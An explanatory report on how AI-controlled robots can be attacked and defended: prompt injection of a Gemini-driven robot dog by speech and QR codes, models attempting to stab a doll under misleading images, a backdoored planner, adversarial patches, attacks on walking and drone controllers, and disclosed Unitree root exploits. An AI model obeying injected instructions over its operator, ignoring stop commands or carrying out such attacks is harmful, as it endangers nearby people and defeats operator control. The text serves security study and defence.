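In August 2026, the group BT6 presented a version of this attack on a walking robot at Black Hat, a US security conference. According to the Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), they used a Unitree Go2 robot dog running two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. They reached the model only through the robot's camera and microphone, without using stolen passwords or changing its firmware.

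In one demonstration, phrases spoken near the robot became part of the model's context and could make the robot's behaviour more aggressive. In another, a QR code contained an instruction to find a person wearing particular shoes, run up and jump. The article's headline claims that the robot attacked someone, but the text reports only that its behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

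BT6 described three kinds of failure. In the first, an outside instruction can make the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's context can replace the operator as the source of commands. In the third, which lasts longer, something the robot heard or read earlier makes it ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders, so it may not respond as expected when an operator shouts "stop".

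The group also examined the Go2's firmware and reported a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people, a command that turns off obstacle avoidance, and combinations of assigned roles that could disable object detection. An attacker who controls the model's instructions may be able to switch off any safeguard that the model can switch off.

This demonstration is the closest match to a takeover of a legged robot by words alone, but the evidence is thin. Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, and the work was presented at a conference rather than as a peer-reviewed experiment. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a robot in real use.

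In *Skynet Starter Kit*, another conference talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that they used prompt injection against the onboard AI agent in Unitree's robots to run their own programs with full privileges. An attacker with that access is no longer limited to the goals that the model can choose.

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested printed instructions more systematically, though on a robot arm. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports that they ran 5,670 trials with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The printed sheets carried ordinary signs, text redefining the task, instructions supposedly from someone in authority, or text directly contradicting the operator's order. Some models were more susceptible than others, and some sheets of the last two kinds had high success rates.

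### RoboSpoof and dangerous orders

RoboSpoof, published in November 2026 by the American company Robocurve, tested whether five models would refuse a dangerous order when the camera images were misleading. The order was dangerous from the start, so the attack didn't need to redirect the robot. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, names the models as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

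Each model controlled a real robot with two arms and received images from three cameras. The five tasks included stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll and pouring water into a toaster. The images were clear, blurred or altered, for example by replacing the doll with an apple. The researchers ran each task 12 times per model with each type of image, for a total of 300 trials per type.

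| Camera images | Attempts at the dangerous task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Altered | 291 of 300 | 97% |

The 97 per cent result is the least surprising, because nothing in a picture of an apple would lead a model to refuse to cut the apple. The attacker would also need to control the video feed to supply that picture, which requires much more access than displaying a poster does.

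The results with blurred images are more informative, because the models couldn't identify the object but often attempted the task anyway. A dirty lens might have a similar effect. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45 per cent of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four models attempted 97 to 100 per cent. The researchers recommend safeguards that stop a robot when it lacks the information to act safely.

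A separate AI model judged whether each trial counted as an attempt, and nobody checked the final positions of the objects. The containers were empty and the electrical socket was dead. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) notes that the researchers supplied both the orders and the altered images. It quotes Robocurve announcing a presentation in a robotics conference's late-breaking session, so the results were very new. The study tested only arm movements, not walking, driving or flying.

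Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not a dependable safeguard either, because *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals in text did not reliably carry over to robot control.

### A hidden trigger and a plan checker

An attacker can also tamper with the model before the robot uses it. Researchers at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in a planning model, so that adding a short trigger to an ordinary request changed the plan. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) describes a demonstration of their method, MuTRAP, on a mobile robot with a Segway base. Asked to cut an apple, the robot put the apple on a board, picked up a plastic knife and cut at a model hand instead. The attack changed the arm's actions, while the base drove normally. A similar change could replace a destination in the plan, but the demonstration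 did not test that.

The team's defence, PROTEA, uses a language model to review the plan one step at a time, taking earlier steps into account. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate" at detecting harmful plans. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a separate guardrail, RoboGuard, because existing safeguards for language models overlook physical risks.

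A plan checker can more easily catch a robot's plan to cut someone's hand than a drone's plan to land on the wrong roof because of a misleading sign. Cutting a hand is wrong in almost any context, but the drone is supposed to land on a roof. To reject the wrong roof, the checker needs reliable information about it, and if that information comes from the model that the sign misled, the checker may repeat the error.

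### Patches that pass for the robot's own arm

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there is no written plan to check. An attacker can use a patch against such a model, computed in much the same way as the patterns used against cars and drones.

Earlier patches were designed to make the model's movements as wrong as possible. They often failed on other models because each robot encodes its movements differently. Researchers noticed that many of these patches came to resemble the joints of a robot arm. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the resemblance by noting that, to reach for a cup, the model has to locate both the cup and its own arm in the image. Even a plain picture of an arm was more effective than several sophisticated attacks.

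This confusion is so disruptive because moving the gripper no longer changes the model's estimate of where the gripper is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gripper is at 0 centimetres, the patch at 10 and the cup at 30. If the model takes the patch for its gripper, it commands a movement of 20 centimetres towards the cup. The real gripper moves but the patch doesn't, so after the next image the model commands another 20 centimetres, and the gripper eventually passes the cup. A drone with a constant GPS bias, by contrast, settles in the wrong place, because its false position moves with it.

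Fu and colleagues designed their patch to cause this confusion directly. They adjusted it to minimise

L = L_suppress + λ L_inject

The first term is small when the model's internal features for the real arm no longer resemble the normal ones. The second is small when the features of the patch resemble those of an arm. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Across 12 victim models, the patch caused an average failure rate of 63.7 per cent, at least 42 percentage points above earlier methods.

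Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to steer a robot arm towards a movement of the attacker's choice, rather than only make it fail (a denial attack). They used patches that look like ordinary pictures, and the attacker needs only to see which movements the model produces for test images. In simulation, the patches succeeded in 79 to 86 per cent of trials against OpenVLA, a widely used model. However, the success rate was 23.5 per cent with no patch and 39.5 per cent with a harmless picture, so the measure evidently counts some ordinary failures as successes. The team also used printed patches to produce chosen movements on a real arm.

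### Comparing the camera with the joints

A patch can change where a model locates the robot's arm in an image, but not the angles of the arm's joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) builds a defence on this difference. The software uses joint angles measured by sensors and the known shape of the arm to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the model's internal features to find which parts of the image the model treats as the arm.

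The software divides the image into small squares. If πₖ is the share of arm-like features in square k, and dₖ is the distance from that square to the nearest place where the arm should be, the mismatch is

D = √( Σₖ πₖ dₖ² )

If the model locates the arm correctly, D is close to zero. If a patch 10 squares away attracts half of the arm-like features, D rises to about 7. When D exceeds a threshold, the software hides the most suspicious squares from the model until D falls again.

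In simulation, OpenVLA completed at most 10 per cent of its tasks under any of the attacks. With the defence, it completed 40 to 75 per cent, compared with 53 to 78 per cent without an attack. The team also asked a real arm to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence, which detected the patch every time.

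The defence also worked against an attacker who understood it. When Wang, Xu and Li designed patches to keep D low, the patches lost most of their effect before they escaped detection. They tested this only in simulation, on one model and one set of tasks. The defence also assumes that the joint sensor readings are correct, and it can miss a patch that changes how the cup looks but not how the arm looks.

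*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead retrains the model to resist patches. On a real arm, a printed patch cut the average success rate from 72 to 23 per cent. After retraining, the arm picked up and placed objects in 74 per cent of trials despite the patch. The success rate for stacking objects, which requires more precision, rose from 14 to 58 per cent. Wang, Xu and Li object that a model trained on known attacks may fail against new ones.

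### How much applies to machines that walk, drive or fly

Most of this evidence comes from robot arms. The main tests in which the whole robot moves are CHAI's, with a simulated drone landing and a small robotic car, and the demonstration on the Go2. The simulated drone and the Go2 both moved in response to planted instructions. The attack on a written plan should carry over most easily to robots that travel, because a destination is another item in the plan.

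The patches are harder to transfer to mobile robots. A fixed camera above a workbench sees the robot arm, but a drone's forward-facing camera usually sees none of the drone. A patch that imitates the robot's body would have little to replace, and the check against the joints would have no visible body to compare them with. On a mobile robot, the check would probably have to compare the motion in the camera image with the motion measured by the wheel or leg sensors or the IMU.

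## Can a learned walking or flying controller be made to fail?

A robot that takes its destination from a language model still needs a controller to keep it balanced. On many legged robots and some experimental drones, that controller is a learned policy, which can fail in situations that ordinary tests almost never produce. To find those situations, researchers train a second network and reward it for making the controller fail.

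### Training on the average

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. At each time step, the policy receives the commanded velocity, the body's rotation and tilt, the angle and speed of every joint, its own last output and the height of the ground at 121 points around the robot. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the targets into torques.

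The policy learns in simulation. At every step t it earns a reward rₜ, mainly for matching the commanded velocity. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where γ is slightly below 1, so that sooner rewards count more, and E is the average over many simulated runs. A policy trained in a single simulated world often falls in the real one. Engineers therefore vary the terrain, the friction, the sensor noise and the pushes from run to run, which is called domain randomisation.

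The training objective J is an average, so a rare sequence of disturbances that topples the robot hardly changes its value, and training does little to correct the weakness. Many tests also use averages. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) reports that its learned walking controller survived 77 per cent of episodes across 60 kinds of disturbance, compared with 50 per cent for a conventional controller. The comparison is fair for those 60 kinds, but it doesn't show how either controller would handle a sequence chosen to make it fall.

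Suppose a robot falls only if someone pushes it ten times in a row, each time in the right one of four directions. Random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts, while an attacker who knows the sequence will succeed every time.

### False readings, altered commands and pushes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the standard mathematical description of an attack on a policy's observations. Let s be the robot's true state. The attacker replaces it with a false state ν(s), which must come from a permitted set B(s), such as all orientations within 3 degrees of the true one. The policy chooses its action from the false state, but the robot moves, and earns its reward, from the true one. The worst the attacker can do from a starting state s₀ is

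V(s₀) = min over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ)) and ν(sₜ) in B(sₜ)

Without the limit B, the attacker could feed the policy anything at all, and the problem would be trivial.

The best policy for normal conditions can perform badly under attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe a three-state example in which the normally optimal policy earns no reward once an attacker swaps the states around, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. They also prove that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state, so designers sometimes have to accept worse results in one situation to get better results in another.

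Attackers can also alter the motor commands or push the robot:

| What the attacker changes | In symbols | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | a = π(s + δ) | The policy picks an action for a state the robot isn't in |
| Motor command | a′ = a + δ | The policy picks a suitable action, but the motors carry out another |
| External force F | s′ = f(s, a, F) | The robot really moves, and its sensors measure this correctly |

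A policy can react to a push because its sensor readings are still correct. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that researchers use "robust" to mean resistance either to false observations or to changes in the environment, so a controller described as robust may resist only one of these.

An attack's effect also depends on which sensor readings it changes. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) disturbed the readings of a simulated four-wheeled robot. The robot still reached its goal when they spread the disturbance evenly over all directions, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when they concentrated the same total disturbance on the readings from the front.

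### Toppling a quadruped, retraining it and attacking again

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test on a real legged robot, a four-legged ANYmal weighing about 50 kilograms. The work began in simulation with a simple policy that walks without measurements of the ground. A second network, the adversary, received the same data as the policy and could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

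An adversary that could push the robot sideways in only one direction learned to make it fall. After the walking policy was retrained against those pushes, a new adversary that could push both ways learned to topple the robot again, mostly by pushing from the side that the first adversary hadn't been allowed to use.

Random testing had not revealed this weakness. The robot didn't fall once in 1,000 trials of four standard tests, which used constant, changing, maximum-strength and sudden pushes. The learned adversary made it fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had five minutes with a joystick, only three toppled the simulated robot. Their average times ranged from 4 to 11.5 seconds. The adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though the team had limited it to five changes a second and withheld the joint readings.

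Shi and colleagues penalised the adversary for every moment the robot stayed up, and rewarded it for tilting and shaking the body and overloading the motors. They also penalised abrupt changes in its output, because otherwise it jumped between its extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Giving the adversary the negative of the walking policy's reward didn't make the robot fall. A fallen robot scores zero under that reward, while one that walks badly collects penalties, so the adversary did better by keeping it stumbling.

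The team then attacked a much stronger policy, which had controlled ANYmal in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots in underground environments. The adversary could falsify the robot's orientation by up to 3 degrees, change its velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. In simulation, none of the three attacks alone made the robot fall, but any two together did.

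On the real robot, the team used only false orientations and velocity commands because it couldn't reproduce the pushes accurately. It then retrained the policy in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 per cent of the time. Finally, it trained new adversaries against the retrained policy.

| Limit on orientation error | Original policy | Retrained policy, new adversary |
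|---|---|---|
| 2° | Stayed up | Stayed up |
| 3° | Fell | Stayed up |
| 5° | Not reported | Stayed up |

The results were the same in simulation and on the real robot, although the team stopped the real one just before it hit the floor. The results show only whether the attack succeeded, not how often the stronger policy failed. Retraining had little effect on normal walking. The average error in following a commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains.

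Conventional controllers can have this weakness too. In simulation, the same method toppled a Unitree A1 quadruped that used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next movements from a physical model.

### When the motors are too strong or too weak

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, looked at motor torques. They multiplied each joint's torque by a fixed factor,

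a′ᵢ = (1 + δᵢ) aᵢ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

and searched for the factors that reduced the reward most. If ε is 0.3, each motor can be up to 30 per cent too strong or too weak for the whole walk. Their search method, differential evolution, needs no access to the policy's network. It tries a population of candidates in simulation, combines the most damaging ones and repeats.

The tests used two standard simulated robots, the four-legged Ant with eight joints and the two-legged Humanoid with 17. The Ant's reward dropped sharply once ε reached 0.3. The strongest attack disturbed three of its legs and left the fourth almost undisturbed, which unbalanced its walk. The Humanoid's reward barely changed, even at an ε of 0.5.

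This is surprising, since two legs are harder to balance on than four. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the Humanoid learned how not to fall because it fell so often during training, and that its joint torques affect its walk less because fewer feet touch the ground. They tested neither explanation. The search may also have missed a damaging combination among the 17 joints, since differential evolution did no better than random guessing on the Humanoid. Fixed factors are also easier to adapt to than errors timed to the robot's steps. Otomo and colleagues were thinking more of motor faults than malicious attacks, and a fixed factor is a reasonable model of a fault.

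### Humanoids under timed attacks

An attack that varies over time had a very different result on a simulated humanoid, the G1. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used an adversary that could disturb both the robot's readings and its motor commands, but received a penalty λ for every step on which it did so. It therefore learned to do nothing on flat ground and to act when the robot was about to climb stairs, where a few small disturbances were enough to make it fall.

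| Training of the policy | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Under random disturbances alone, the second policy looks nearly as good as the third. The last figure needs some caution because the third policy had trained against this kind of attack. The team didn't attack the real G1, but adversarial training also helped the robot with ordinary difficulties. In 20 trials on each type of terrain, its success rate rose from 45 to 85 per cent on stairs and from 55 to 90 per cent on slopes.

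In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents repeatedly revised attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the robot's mission. When a defence was tested against an attack known to work without one, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 episodes. One defence rejected large false tilt readings, but false IMU readings still made the robot fall. A later attack kept its false rotation below the alarm threshold.

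A more drastic defence is to do without the IMU. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) presents a humanoid balance policy that receives only joint measurements, so sound or radio interference with the IMU couldn't mislead it. The policy was less robust than one with an IMU, but a real robot using it kept its balance and recovered from pushes.

### Learned drone flight

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) attacked controllers designed to respect safety limits. The attacker had no access to the controllers' internal workings. On a task called DroneRun, false observations raised the average safety-violation score from 0 to 256 per episode. As the permitted disturbance grew, the drone's reward also rose, from 829 to 964, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have noticed nothing wrong.

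Fixed-wing aircraft seem to degrade more gradually. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) tested a learned controller in 1,000 trials with random errors in the model of the aircraft and 1,000 with errors chosen by an adversary. The largest deviation from the flight path averaged 6.5 metres with random errors and 8 metres with the adversary. A plane slightly off its path can correct itself later, but a walking robot that misplaces a foot may fall before it can recover.

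Altered motor commands are more dangerous to a drone. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studied a learned controller whose pitch, roll, thrust and speed commands an attacker could overwrite after the policy had produced them. With one command corrupted, the drone completed 40 per cent of its missions and crashed in 47 per cent. *ARMOR* (2025), a learned controller designed to withstand false sensor readings, did only slightly better, completing 50 per cent and crashing in 36 per cent. It could do little against the attack, which happens after the policy has finished.

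ASGARD adds a small network between the policy and the motors to repair the commands. With it, the drone completed 95 per cent of missions without a crash when one command was corrupted, and 67 per cent when all four were. The attacker in this study must already be able to change the flight computer's memory. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the networks are in read-only memory, where the attacker can't change them. Their design shortens the time in which an attacker can change a command but doesn't eliminate it, because the repaired command still has to travel to the motors.

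### Could an outsider do this?

These adversaries have abilities that a real attacker rarely has. Shi's adversary receives the robot's joint angles and speeds and chooses a new false orientation 50 times a second. The adversary used on the G1 also receives information that exists only in the simulator, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues assume full access to the policy's network. An attacker could get the necessary knowledge by buying the same model of robot and training an adversary on it, but would still need a way to deliver the errors to someone else's robot at the right moments.

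Someone who had broken into the robot's software could do that, but wouldn't need to, since they could command a fall directly. Half of the attack on the real ANYmal consisted of false velocity commands, and an attacker who controls those can walk the robot off a ledge. In simulation, Shi's adversary learned a similar tactic by itself, turning the robot towards the edge of a staircase before toppling it.

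By contrast, an attacker outside the robot, such as one using sound against the IMU, can cause large errors but has little control over their timing. Tu's team usually needed longer to tune a tone by hand than Shi's adversary would need to topple the robot several times. A robot that withstands carefully timed errors of 5 degrees may still fall when its readings swing wildly, so the retraining results are weak evidence of how it would handle such an attack.

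The stress tests are more informative about accidents. Shi and colleagues measured ordinary orientation errors of almost 3 degrees while ANYmal walked on a flat indoor floor, so the size of their attack was realistic. They call the risk of such a failure in normal operation non-negligible. But they didn't measure how often natural errors form a damaging sequence, and they report that the original policy rarely failed in the field.

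### Borrowed evidence

Few security studies have tested legged robots directly. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* graded its sources by how directly they applied. Only 15 had peer-reviewed validation on quadrupeds, while 74 were peer-reviewed work from other fields, such as cars and drones, and 42 were manufacturers' documents, vulnerability notices and similar material. (These add up to 131, one more than the survey's stated total of 130.)

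Even the 15 aren't all about movement. One describes a way into Unitree robots over Bluetooth, which is a serious weakness but doesn't involve the policy that keeps the robot balanced. The survey also probably undercounts research on learned controllers, because it covers only robots with a human operator and excluded 189 papers on fully autonomous systems. That research is also limited, because most of the attacks on robot control listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* were tested on simulated benchmarks.

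*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) found 89 relevant studies and no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. Only a few studies followed an attack from one part of a robot to another. Results from cars are a poor substitute because a car with a corrupted tilt reading stays upright.

### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for a policy that does well against its own worst attacker:

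maximise over π: min over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Engineers alternate between training the attacker and training the policy, as Shi's team did. Each round corrects only the weaknesses the attacker found, and Shi's team says it has no guarantee of finding them all.

Attacking a policy too often during training makes it overly cautious. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues disturbed their humanoid at every step, it performed worse in undisturbed conditions than a policy trained with ordinary randomisation. Attacking only at vulnerable moments reduced this loss, but when the team set the penalty λ too high, attacks became so rare that the policy learned little from them.

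Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that simply adding attacked examples to the training often made it unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They instead penalised the policy for choosing very different actions in neighbouring states. Their reason was a bound on the reward that an attacker can take away:

loss ≤ α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |r|

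Here ŝ is any false state the attacker may use in place of s, and D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to the same set of actions in s and in ŝ. If a small error in the state hardly changes the action, the attacker can't gain much.

The bound is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the total reward can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about half a per cent.

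### What a certificate can cover

Other methods calculate a guaranteed minimum performance for a trained policy. Most of them add random noise to the observations. If the policy copes with that noise, a small shift added by an attacker is hard to distinguish from it and can't change the outcome much.

In the simplest version, the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ, and the robot stays up with probability p₀ when nobody attacks. The attacker adds errors δ₁, δ₂ and so on, fixed in advance, with total size D = √(Σ δₜ²). The probability of staying up is then at least

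p ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₀) − D/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p₀ is 95 per cent and D equals σ, the robot stays up at least 74 per cent of the time.

D grows with the length of the walk. At 50 steps a second, a ten-second walk has 500 steps, so a constant error δ gives D = δ√500, or about 22δ. With noise of 1 degree, the 74 per cent guarantee covers constant errors only up to 0.045 degrees, far below the 3 degrees that toppled ANYmal. More noise would extend the guarantee, but the robot would have to walk with that noise all the time. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that the proof becomes harder when the attacker can react to what the robot does.

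The published certificates mostly concern reward rather than falls. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on a policy's average total reward, or on a chosen percentile of it. An average can look acceptable even if some runs end in a crash. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore gives bad outcomes more weight. It reports that training a policy to be more cautious raised the guaranteed minimum up to a point, then lowered it because the policy became too conservative to earn much reward.

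All these guarantees apply only to errors within a limit chosen beforehand. A designer can base that limit on the sensor's normal errors, but an attacker with a loudspeaker doesn't have to stay within it.

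## How have machines been taken over outside the laboratory?

Researchers who attack a robot in a laboratory know which signal they sent and how the robot responded. After an incident outside the laboratory, investigators may have only a damaged machine or a claim by one side in a war. To confirm a takeover, they need evidence that the machine moved wrongly and that an attacker's input made it do so. Confirmed interference establishes only that jamming or false signals reached the machine. In many widely reported robot "hacks", researchers found and published a way to take control, and there is no sign that anyone misused it.

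In 2013, the University of Texas team led a yacht off course after its owners had invited the team aboard. This meets the standard for a confirmed takeover, but hostile takeovers are harder to confirm.

### The RQ-170 captured by Iran

In December 2011, Iranian forces captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American surveillance drone, near the city of Kashmar in north-eastern Iran. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American, but the two countries disagree about why it came down. Iran said that its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. The US Department of Defense said that it had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan.

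An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran jammed the drone's control links, which left it flying on autopilot with GPS. He said Iran then sent false GPS signals, so the drone landed in Iran when its computed position was its home base in Afghanistan.

This is possible in principle. In the worked example of the hovering drone, a constant bias b moves the true position to r − b, so a drone whose set point is its home runway would land as normal, but somewhere else. The ground there would have to be at the same height as the runway, or the attacker would have to falsify the drone's height reading as well.

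The main evidence for an electronic attack is that the drone looked largely intact when Iran displayed it. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, argued that this ruled out an engine or navigation failure and left either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. But a glitch could happen without an attack, and some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces, which Iran reassembled and painted.

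American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly with gyroscopes and accelerometers rather than GPS. This makes Iran's claim of GPS spoofing less likely but doesn't rule it out, because inertial navigation drifts and designers often correct it with satellite fixes. Iran certainly captured the drone, but whether it used spoofing is unproven. In 2013 it released footage that it said came from the drone. Even if genuine, the footage shows only that Iran could read the drone's data, not how it brought the drone down.

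### Aircraft and ships

Interference with satellite navigation is much better documented. In 2024, jamming near Russian airspace disrupted the GPS signal of a Royal Air Force plane carrying the British defence secretary, Grant Shapps. The same thing happened in May 2026 to a plane carrying his successor, John Healey, after he visited British soldiers in Estonia. The interference was confirmed in both cases, but nobody took over either plane. Pilots have checklists for navigating without GPS.

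During the 2026 Iran war, many ships near the Strait of Hormuz appeared to be on land. Reports described this as GPS jamming of uncertain origin, but the false locations point to spoofing, since jamming alone would normally leave a receiver without a position. Outsiders could see the error because ships broadcast the position their own receivers compute.

A ship can have a false position without having gone off course. A crew can easily spot a false position on dry land, whereas the false drift in the yacht experiment was small enough to seem natural. The interference could still cause an accident, especially if oil tankers in a crowded strait can't rely on the positions they receive from one another.

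Jamming may have contributed to one fatal crash. In May 2026, a light aircraft on a medical evacuation flight hit the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military was testing GPS interference at the nearby White Sands Missile Range at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, is examining what role jamming might have played. The timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Whether jamming contributed depends on whether the aircraft lost its GPS signal and whether the pilot was relying on it.

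Military drones face jamming far more routinely. In April 2023, Russia jammed GPS in 15 of its own regions to counter Ukrainian drones. This can send a drone off course even though it receives no false position. Suppose the drone has to navigate by its accelerometers alone, and they have a constant error a. After time t, its position is wrong by

e = ½at²

With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. It may well miss its target, but this is a denial attack rather than a steering attack, as defined earlier, because the attacker hasn't chosen where the drone goes.

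### Reaching the motion computer

An attacker who gets into the computer that runs a robot's controller doesn't need a false sensor signal. A GPS spoofer has to estimate the drone's set point r and keep adjusting b as the drone moves. On the motion computer, the attacker can read both the set point and the state estimate, and replace r with a new set point r′. The robot then goes to

x = r′

The attacker can also replace the controller or switch off its safety checks. This usually requires root access, meaning unrestricted control over a computer's software. In other cases the attacker only has to send commands that the robot accepts as coming from its operator.

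The most widely reported examples concern robots made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, which, like many robots, use a Bluetooth connection to set up Wi-Fi. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in this connection that affected the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, attributes the flaw to firmware that the models share.

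The Unitree robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages, but the keys were built into the firmware and Makris had already published them. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use them to pass as an authorised user. The robots also failed to check the Wi-Fi name and password they received, so an attacker could hide a command there that the robot would run with root access. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could also find and infect others nearby without any user action.

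The two had first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. About a year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a report that independent researchers had not documented any public patch release.

### UniBLEed and its disputed fix

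In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, research describing two more ways to get root access to Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Both attacks reach what Unitree calls the Locomotion PC, which controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep.

The first attack required a connection to the robot's network but no login, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. The robot's chatbot accepted files without properly checking where they would be stored. An attacker could therefore place a program in a folder that another part of the system trusted, and have the robot run it.

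The second attack started over Bluetooth. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. Laflamme used the key to change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, then exploited a memory error in the Bluetooth software to run his own commands.

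INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes this attack as requiring no credentials, which is true only of the first Bluetooth contact. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the later steps needed the key, and therefore a Unitree account. Accounts were free, so this was a very low barrier before the cloud service was fixed.

Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, but tested whether the attack could spread on only two, in the same room. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his warning that an attacker could tamper with the robot's movement software and disable its collision detection. A G1 weighs about 40 kilograms, so this would endanger people nearby. But Laflamme demonstrated root access, and presents such tampering as a possible consequence of it.

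Unitree fixed the cloud service in July 2026. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the particular robot or a key obtained earlier, so the attack no longer works in the form Laflamme demonstrated.

Accounts of the firmware fix differ, partly because they date from different times. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version. In early September, Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but had not said whether public firmware included them. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) quoted Laflamme as saying that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it himself. The firmware fix is therefore probable but unverified, whereas the cloud fix is well established.

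The G1 EDU that Laflamme attacked used a key tied to the individual robot instead of relying only on keys that Makris had published. This suggests that Unitree had changed, for that model, the original check that UniPwn exploited, though it offers little evidence about the other three models.

### A robot dog with an open control page

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's advisory on version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app describes three serious flaws found by Spanish researchers. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, then view its camera feeds, change its sensors, steer it or trigger its emergency stop.

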